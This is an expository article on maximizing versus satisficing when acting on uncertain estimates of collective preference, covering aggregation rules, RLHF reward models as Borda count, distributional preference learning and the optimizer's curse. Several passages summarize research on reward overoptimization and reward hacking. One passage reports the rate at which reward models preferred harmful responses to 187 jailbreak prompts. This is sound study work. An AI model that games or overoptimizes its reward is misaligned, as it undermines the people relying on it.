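# Satisficing versus maximizing when acting on uncertain estimates of collective preference

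## Choosing for a population whose preferences are only estimated

Maximizing and satisficing are two policies for acting on behalf of a population with only an uncertain estimate of what it wants. The decision-maker may be a planner with a survey, an election rule that turns ballots into a winner, or an AI system trained on human ratings. Each needs a collective preference, which is a ranking or score of the options for the whole population, built from its members' preferences by some aggregation rule. A maximizer picks the option that scores highest on the best single estimate of that collective preference. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough across the range of preferences the evidence allows. *What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposed a version of this policy as a general standard of rational choice under deep uncertainty.

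### The decision problem

Number the people from 1 to n, and let uᵢ(x) be the utility of option x to person i, a number that stands for how much that person wants x. An aggregation rule turns the n utilities into one score. A standard choice is average welfare, the mean utility of an option over everyone in the population:

W(x) = (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

A chooser who knew every utility could calculate the average welfare of each option. In practice, the chooser has answers from only some of the people about some of the options, and several hypotheses about what everyone wants fit those answers. Each hypothesis h fixes every person's utility uᵢ(x, h) for each option x, and therefore the option's average welfare W(x, h). The evidence and the chooser's prior beliefs give each hypothesis a probability p(h). A decision rule takes all of this and returns an option or a lottery over options.

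A point estimate discards most of the information in that table. It is a single best guess of the collective preference, which the chooser then treats as known. The guess can be the most likely value or the mean across hypotheses, and these can favor different options.

### What the utilities have to mean

Numbers attached to preferences often carry less information than they appear to. An ordinal representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences uses the term, requires only that the preferred option get the larger number, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 1000, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. In a cardinal representation, the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. The usual way to measure these gaps is to look at choices between lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. If someone is indifferent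 between getting B for sure and a coin flip between A and C, their utility for B is halfway between their utilities for A and C.

Averaging also requires a scale that people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts aggregation rules by the comparisons between people that they require. Adding up utilities requires comparing the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss. Maximin, which ranks options by how well the worst-off person does, requires comparing people's levels of welfare instead. Without any such comparisons, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. It shows that, with more than two options, no rule can rank them consistently for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options, and avoid making one person a dictator. Comparisons between people are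 harder to defend if welfare is private experience than if it is, say, a list of objective goods.

The usual argument for taking the sum or average is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to AI training. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, obey the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society's preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then social welfare has to be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of scale. Without the symmetry condition, it is a weighted sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighted form for an AI system whose decisions affect many people.

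Average welfare still doesn't depend on how welfare is distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both options have the same average welfare, 2.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose a town of 10,000 wants to know whether its residents would rather have the library open on Sundays or on Monday evenings. So far it has asked twelve of them, and seven said Sunday. The town's uncertainty comes from ignorance, and asking another thousand people would remove most of it. Now suppose the town asks everybody, and 8,000 want Sundays while 2,000 want Monday evenings. Nothing is left to find out, but the residents still disagree. Surveying more people gives a more exact measure of disagreement without removing it.

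Machine-learning researchers draw a nearby line, between epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge in the model) and aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the data that no amount of learning removes). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in models of human preference, gives the standard way to split the two. Leaving out the description of the question asked, which stays fixed, it is:

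Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | θ]) + E[Var(Y | θ)]

Here Y is one person's answer, coded 1 for Sunday and 0 for Monday, and θ stands for the unknown facts about the population, in this case the share who want Sundays. The first term measures how much predictions differ across the still-plausible values of θ, and it shrinks as answers come in. The second is the spread that would remain if θ were known. After the full count, θ is known to be 0.8, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

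That 0.16 can reflect noise as well as disagreement, though, because a town in which every resident answers at random, saying "Sunday" 80% of the time, would produce the same figure. Some methods meant to separate the sources of uncertainty also fail to distinguish noise from firm differences of opinion. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance by the spread among several separately trained value estimates, and disagreement by the spread among several people's ratings of the same action. It then treats those ratings as noisy samples of one underlying reward, which assumes that the raters all want the same thing.

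Repeated ratings suggest that this assumption often fails. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines datasets in which several people rated the same item, and the ratings frequently fall into separate, polarized groups. Small independent errors around a shared opinion would more naturally give a single heap. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier research that traces such splits to ambiguous wording, to subjective interpretation and to real differences in values. It also cites PRISM, a dataset of feedback on AI responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that what people want from these systems is subjective and depends on context. (Ambiguity is an awkward case. Two people who read a question differently may agree once somebody rewords it, so a better question can remove some apparent disagreement that more answers to the old one would not.)

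The phrase "the whole distribution of preferences" can therefore mean either a probability distribution over hypotheses about what the population wants or the distribution of utilities across the people in it. An option that does well over the first distribution may still treat some people in the population very badly.

### Where an AI system's estimate comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model on people's preferences. The options are the responses the model could give. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers usually first train the model to imitate good human-written responses, then show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. In one pair from the PRISM dataset, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named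 Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second response.

From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by predicting which ones people prefer. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

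A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences.

This formula uses a single r for everyone who answers. Liu and colleagues separate the question of whose preferences a reward model represents from the question of how reliably anyone can estimate them. On the first, they ask whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility for each user or some robust aggregate. On the second, *RewardUQ* reports that most methods produce one score per response and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. The standard reward model therefore reduces both the differences between people and the uncertainty about their preferences to a single number.

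In the last stage the developers train the language model to earn a high score while staying close to where it began. The model's policy, π, is the probability it gives to each response. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, τ × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all responses y

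The divergence is zero when the two policies match and large when the new policy, π, often gives responses that the old policy, π₀, seldom gave. If π₀ chooses among four options with equal probability and π always chooses the same one, the divergence is log 4, about 1.4. If π₀ chooses that option only 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its type in 2026. It adds that "KL distance" is a colloquialism, since the quantity does not meet the formal requirements for a distance. For example, it is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the four-option case makes it infinite. KL is also an imperfect measure of how hard a system has optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that different training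 methods reach similar gains with very different amounts of KL. It also notes that a small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter behavior substantially with little increase in KL.

### An example with two groups and two hypotheses

A small example involves both kinds of uncertainty. Group A makes up 80% of a population and group B makes up 20%. Everyone within a group has the same utilities, and all utilities are cardinal and on one common scale. The chooser can keep the status quo, S, or adopt one of three alternatives, X, Y and Z. Two hypotheses about what people want remain plausible given the evidence, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. They differ only in how X would affect group B.

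| Option | Utility to A | Utility to B, hypothesis 1 | Utility to B, hypothesis 2 | Average welfare, hypothesis 1 | Average welfare, hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | −20 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Z | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The average for X under hypothesis 1 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and the other averages are calculated the same way.

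A maximizer that takes the most likely hypothesis as its point estimate assumes hypothesis 1 and picks X, which under that hypothesis has an average welfare of 8.8, against 7.2 for Z, 6.8 for Y and 5.0 for S. But there is a 40% chance that hypothesis 2 is true, in which case X has the lowest average of the four. Group A would still be 5 points better off than under the status quo, while group B would be 25 points worse off.

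Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, perhaps 80% of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gain a little, but the low-income students lose a great deal because they relied on that information to work out how to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a customer's income "hidden context" because it shapes the feedback but is never an input to the reward model.

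In the four-option example, the only unknown is the utility of X to group B, which a good survey of that group would reveal. The survey wouldn't remove the disagreement between the groups, because group A likes X best and group B likes Y best under both hypotheses. Combining the ignorance and the disagreement into one probability distribution hides this difference. If we draw a person and a hypothesis at random, X gives that person 10 with probability 0.8, 4 with probability 0.12 and −20 with probability 0.08. The same distribution describes a population whose preferences are fully known, where 80% of people are certain to get 10, 12% are certain to get 4 and 8% are certain to get −20, so a survey would only confirm the harm.

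The example also depends on its utility scale. Adding a constant to all of group B's utilities would not change the ranking by average welfare, but multiplying them by seven would put Y ahead of X under hypothesis 1, by 14.0 to 13.6. With only ordinal information, most of the difference between the hypotheses would disappear. Group B ranks the options Y, S, X, Z under hypothesis 1 and Y, S, Z, X under hypothesis 2, which shows that X and Z trade places but not that X drops by 24 points.

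### Two ways to fail

One way to compare maximizing and satisficing is by how well each resists overoptimization, which means optimizing an imperfect estimate so hard that the estimated score rises while the true value falls. Gao and colleagues study this in reward models and connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If hypothesis 2 is true, the move from S to X is a small example, because the estimated average rises from 5.0 to 8.8 while the true average falls from 5.0 to 4.0.

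The other test is whether a rule protects minorities from harm, and here a better estimate may not help. Z's effects are certain. It raises average welfare by 2.2 points over the status quo but takes group B from 5 to 0. X also leaves group B one point below where it started when hypothesis 1 is true, even if the estimate behind the choice is exactly right. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several recent papers on RLHF's undesirable properties, including a tendency to give minority groups less weight when developers pool everyone's feedback. A group floor, which is a minimum utility that an option must give every group, addresses that harm directly. But applying it requires an estimate of what the group wants, and the least certain number in the example's table is the one for the minority.

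## What a single estimate of collective preference keeps and loses

### The most likely value and the mean

In the four-option example, the choice depends on which point estimate the chooser uses. The most likely hypothesis favors X, but the mean takes both hypotheses into account. X's expected average welfare is 0.6 × 8.8 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 6.88, which puts it behind Z:

| Option | Average welfare, most likely hypothesis | Expected average welfare |
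|---|---|---|
| X | 8.8 | 6.88 |
| Z | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Y | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| S | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean can stand in for the whole distribution here because average welfare is linear in the unknown quantity, which is group B's utility from X. Each extra point of that utility adds 0.2 to the average, whatever the starting level. Group B's mean utility from X is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5.6, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5.6) gives 6.88 again. More generally, if θ is the unknown and W(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)θ, then:

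E[W(x, θ)] = a(x) + b(x)E[θ]

So a chooser who wants the highest expected average welfare loses nothing by keeping only the mean of θ. Keeping only the most likely value can lead to a worse choice, because that value doesn't depend on the utilities under the less likely hypothesis. It would still be 4 if hypothesis 2 put group B's utility at −2,000. X has the highest expected welfare only if hypothesis 1 has a probability above two-thirds, but a maximizer that uses the most likely hypothesis picks X if that probability is above one-half.

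Using the mean instead of the most likely value changes the choice from X to Z, which gives group B nothing. The mean correctly accounts for the ignorance about X but not for the disagreement between the groups, because group A's gains can still offset group B's losses. Y would give group B 6 points and lower expected average welfare by only 0.4, but a maximizer of that average would still choose Z.

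The mean isn't enough for nonlinear objectives. Suppose the chooser wants X to meet a group floor of 0, and hypothesis 2 has a probability of only 0.1. Group B's mean utility from X is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6, which is above the floor, even though X has a 10% chance of falling 20 points below it.

### What a reward model estimates from pooled comparisons

All of this assumes that the chooser can estimate mean utilities. Developers of AI systems mostly have pairwise comparisons instead, and they fit the reward model's scores by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. Each comparison contributes:

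log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the total loss if the winner's score is 2 points higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower. With only two options and an 80–20 split, the loss is lowest when the more popular option scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher, because the model then predicts an 80% chance that it wins.

With more options, one score per option has to fit every pairing at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda score is its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn rival:

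B(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)]

Here P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and z is drawn from whatever distribution of options the developers used to build the comparisons. An option compared with itself counts as a tie, with a share of one-half.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each option's score be set independently of the others. In what follows, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the predicted chance that an option wins when its score leads by t.

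1. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That derivative is proportional to E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]. Setting it to zero gives B(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))], so the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals y's actual win rate.
2. Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], which is the predicted win rate of an option with score t. This function is the same for every option, and it rises with t because σ does.
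3. Step 1 now reads B(y) = f(r(y)). Since f always rises, y has a higher score than y′ exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The loss sometimes has no minimum, for example when one option wins every comparison, because raising that option's score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still follows Borda count in such cases if developers add a small penalty on large scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a reward model, also raises the probability of responses in Borda order.

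In the four-option example, suppose that people always choose the option they prefer and that all pairings are equally common. X has the highest Borda score under both hypotheses, 0.775 under the first and 0.725 under the second. Z comes next with 0.525 and 0.575 respectively, followed by Y with 0.475 and S with 0.225 under both. The hypotheses differ only in group B's votes between X and Z, which don't change the ranking, so a reward model with unlimited data would put X first even if hypothesis 2 were true.

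The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developers collect, as Shirali and colleagues point out. If S made up 70% of the options in the comparisons and the other three made up 10% each, Y would overtake Z under both hypotheses, even though nobody's preferences had changed. This is because everybody prefers Y to S, but group B prefers S to Z, so frequent comparisons with S raise Y relative to Z.

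### Breadth of support and strength of preference

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that rewards broad acceptability. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the rule can depart from average welfare. The first option gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and everyone else 0. The second gives 90% of people 3 and the other 10% 1. The third gives everyone 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pairing a majority prefers the option with the higher average. Yet the second option has the highest Borda score, at 0.60, against 0.57 for the first and 0.33 for the third. It loses to the first option but scores higher overall because it beats the third with 90% of the vote, while the first gets only 60% against either rival.

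Borda count replaces utilities with rankings. If all options appear equally often in the comparisons, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Once an option is at the bottom of someone's ranking, making it worse for that person doesn't change its score. In the college-admissions case, this is how a mild preference among high-income customers can outweigh a strong need among low-income ones.

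Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can be a safeguard as well as a loss, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues report the opposite complaint, that Borda count favors bland options over distinctive ones. Favoring compromise is also not the same as protecting a minority. Under hypothesis 2, X wins easily even though a fifth of the population ranks it last.

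Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking and the ranking by average welfare agree if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Ordinary noise in the answers might meet these conditions, but disagreement about particular options usually won't, because some options divide people much more than others. In the example, everyone gets 5 from S, while X leaves the two groups as much as 30 points apart.

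Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace a split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, which discards even the size of the majority. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Group A decides every contest in the example, so group B's answers would have no effect.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

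Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher score. But the proof assumes each option's score can be set independently, and a real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. In a simple version, each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every response.

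*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting reward can violate unanimity in this linear setting, ranking one option above another even though every voter prefers the second. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses.

A version with four options shows how this happens. Each has two features:

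| Option | Features | Utility to 80% of voters (sum of features) | Utility to 20% of voters (minus the first feature) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.81 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1.06 |
| c′ | (−0.002, 0.003) | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0006 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, and the two groups disagree about every other pair. The weights that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over all six pairings are about 0.75 for the first feature and 0.30 for the second, which ranks c′ just below c. Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than two-thirds of the first, and such weights fit the other five pairings less well. Because c and c′ are almost identical, misranking them adds very little to the loss.

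The theorem has limited practical implications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two options in the original construction as differing only by a vanishing perturbation, so reversing their ranking has little effect on welfare. The theorem rules out a guarantee that trained reward models will preserve unanimous preferences, but it doesn't show how often they reverse one, or by how much.

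*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the guarantee of respecting unanimous preferences also fails for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. The paper also finds that linear rewards regain the guarantee, under some further assumptions, with idealized data in which the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Ge and colleagues instead construct a different rule for the linear setting that always respects unanimous preferences.

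### Identical votes, different welfare

It might seem that a better fitting method could recover average welfare from the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can do so in general, with an example of two populations choosing between options a and b. Option a is worth 0 to everyone in both. Each population splits evenly over b:

| | Utility of b to one half | Utility of b to the other half | Average | Share preferring b |
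|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

Average welfare favors b in the first population and a in the second, but the votes are the same. Any method that turns votes into scores must return the same scores for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the 50% vote share more precise.

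The four-option example has the same problem. Suppose group B ranks X last because X gives its members a utility u below zero. X's average welfare is 8 + 0.2u, so at u = −0.1 it is 7.98, the highest of the four, and at u = −20 it is 4.0, the lowest. Group B would vote the same way in both cases, so more answers to the same question cannot show which one holds. This is still ignorance, because another kind of information could resolve it.

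The populations above answer without error. If people answer at random around their preferences, as in the Bradley–Terry model, their answers are more mixed when the choice is close, so vote shares carry some information about strength of preference. But when people differ, that information isn't enough to determine the average preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer y to y′ by 0.51 points, so each chooses y about 62.5% of the time, while the other 20% prefer y′ by 10 points and almost never choose y. Then y gets 0.8 × 62.5% = 50% of the votes. It would get the same share if nobody cared either way, although in this population y′ is better by about 1.6 points on average.

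Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the right target for a single policy that has to serve everyone. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's utilities, which doesn't affect the ranking by average welfare but can change the ranking under a rule such as maximin. Developers lack information about who gave which answer. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can partly correct direct preference optimization. With answers from every type of user on every pair, they can learn the best policy, but only by a method that discards every pair on which the types disagree. Developers could instead ask for ratings on a common scale, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to people's actual utilities by least squares recovers the mean. A chooser who has only votes can still limit the worst-case loss of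 welfare, which distortion measures.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The spread is meant to capture the effect of hidden context, such as who is answering or what standard they apply. It would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because it doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data.

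They built two versions. One gives each response y a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The other, the categorical version, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Both fit the distributions by making the observed choices as likely as possible. In the normal version, the loss when someone prefers y to z is:

−log Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

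Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for y exceeds one drawn independently for z. Independence is a simplification, because the same person judges both responses and their utility for one may be strongly correlated with their utility for the other.

A first test used artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 had utility a, while an option a at 0.8 or above had utility 2a or 0, depending on a hidden fair coin flip. The average utility of every option was therefore a. The ordinary single score instead followed Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4. The distributional models correctly gave high variance to the options affected by the coin flip.

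The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared an AI assistant's replies, judging half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When the two halves are combined, the standard used for each comparison becomes a hidden context. In the original data, however, the models could infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B into several reward models.

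They tested these on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agrees with human choices on ordinary prompts. For the distributional models, they also ranked responses by the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of a response's distribution lies below.

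| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

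The improvement came from ranking responses by a low quantile of the estimated distribution. When they ranked responses by mean, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the single-score model. A response that is helpful but harmful tends to have a high mean and a wide spread, so a low quantile penalizes it. In the best result, jailbreak failures fell from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25, while helpfulness accuracy was two points below the single-score model's.

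The distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the version that models scores as normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

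These 2023 results concern a small model's scores for fixed pairs of responses. The experiment did not train a chatbot on those scores. The hidden context was a pair of labeling standards, half of it supplied by GPT-3.5, rather than a division between groups of people.

If the chooser in the four-option example knew the full distribution of utilities across both people and hypotheses, it could compare the options by their 0.01 quantiles, which are −20 for X, 0 for Z, 5 for S and 6 for Y. It would then choose Y. With any quantile above 0.2, it would ignore group B and choose X again. A distributional model is also limited by its data. It could not distinguish the two populations that split evenly over option b, because they would give it identical comparisons too.

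### What later distributional models changed

Later researchers trained distributional models on data in which several people had judged each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found clear disagreement about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length, formatting and unclear requests were common causes. Standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart in these pairs as in pairs on which people agreed. A distributional model trained on every individual label distinguished the two kinds of pair better. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

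*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of the normal version, which cannot determine its scale or zero point from comparisons. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects a ranking by low quantile, but both can change whether an option meets a fixed standard, such as a group floor.

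Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels per response, for whether it exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, the standard deviation is:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

The mean is then τ₁ + sΦ⁻¹(q₁). For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the resulting scale isn't based directly on human judgments.

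The gains varied by test. After training on MultiPref, one version with the extra labels reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, against 73.2% for the plain normal model. On the PPE-P benchmark, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, the picks made with lower quantiles scored higher on a larger reward model.

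A normal distribution has a single peak, so it poorly describes a population split into two camps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a distribution over discrete ratings, which can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* assumes no fixed shape and generates sample scores by gradually removing noise from random numbers. For helpfulness, its distributions matched people's repeated ratings more closely than a single fixed distribution used for all responses. They had several peaks in 63.2% of cases where people's ratings were polarized, but also in 37.6% of cases where people nearly agreed, so several peaks are weak evidence of a real split.

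The diffusion model also allowed a broader test of a cautious choice rule than the 187 jailbreak pairs did. Ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, instead of by the mean alone, raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80% when picking the best of 32 responses. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to choose. On another benchmark, RMB, setting aside the 30% of cases with the most uncertain rankings raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

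## Why maximizing an estimate amplifies its errors

When a reward model picks the best of 32 responses, the winner's score is probably too high. A response can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and choosing the top score selects for both. A planner who ranks projects by estimated benefit has the same problem. It arises even if each estimate is unbiased, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

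### The optimizer's curse

Suppose option i has a true value μᵢ, and the chooser sees only an estimate, Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ averages zero. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate. Call that option w and the truly best option b.

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as b's, so E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b].
2. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so b's estimate is right on average and E[V_b] = μ_b.
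3. No option is better than b, so μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

It follows that E[V_w] ≥ E[μ_w], so the winner's estimate is never too low on average, and it is too high on average if errors sometimes put another option ahead of the best one. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

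The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average overestimate is then the expected maximum of n such draws:

∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The integral is about 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large n it grows roughly like √(2 log n), so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

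The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, replacing figures in the original paper that were too low because of a simulation error.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
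|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Gelman stresses that the curse makes forecasts too optimistic but does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The bias affects the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, or when the chooser compares the winner with a familiar option such as the status quo.

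### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, sets out the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed. The chooser starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it on the estimates with Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V has a normal error with variance s², the posterior mean is:

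m + (τ² / (τ² + s²)) × (V − m)

Noisier estimates shrink more toward m. For a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 1.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2. An estimate of 3.0 with error variance 4 shrinks to 3.0 × 1/5 = 0.6. The option with the higher original estimate now ranks lower.

Using posterior means instead of raw estimates removes the bias completely if the prior is correct. Each option's posterior mean is its expected true value given everything the chooser knows, including all the estimates. Picking the option with the highest posterior mean adds no new information, so its expected true value doesn't change. Raw estimates lack this property because they are unbiased only before their values are known.

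Maximizing is still useful after shrinkage. Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values come from the same prior, and every estimate has an error variance of 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and the highest averages √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6. The posterior mean for that option averages 2.3, so the chooser gets half the raw estimate on average, but far more than the 0 expected from a random option.

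A maximizer with the right distribution can therefore deal with the optimizer's curse without satisficing, by maximizing the posterior mean instead of the raw estimate. The case for more caution rests on wrong priors, errors that optimization itself selects for, and heavy-tailed errors.

### Wrong priors

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* soon asked where the prior should come from. Shrinkage guarantees an unbiased result only if the chooser's assumptions about the true values and the errors are correct. With the 1,000 options, suppose the chooser believes the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. The top estimate of 4.6 then shrinks only to 3.7, so the chooser would pick that option over one certain to be worth 3, even though the top option's true value still averages 2.3.

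A partial solution is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, which is called hierarchical Bayes. If 1,000 estimates have a variance of 2 and the error variance is known to be 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. This works best with many similar options. It helps less with an option unlike any seen before, and the estimated prior depends on which options the chooser treats as similar.

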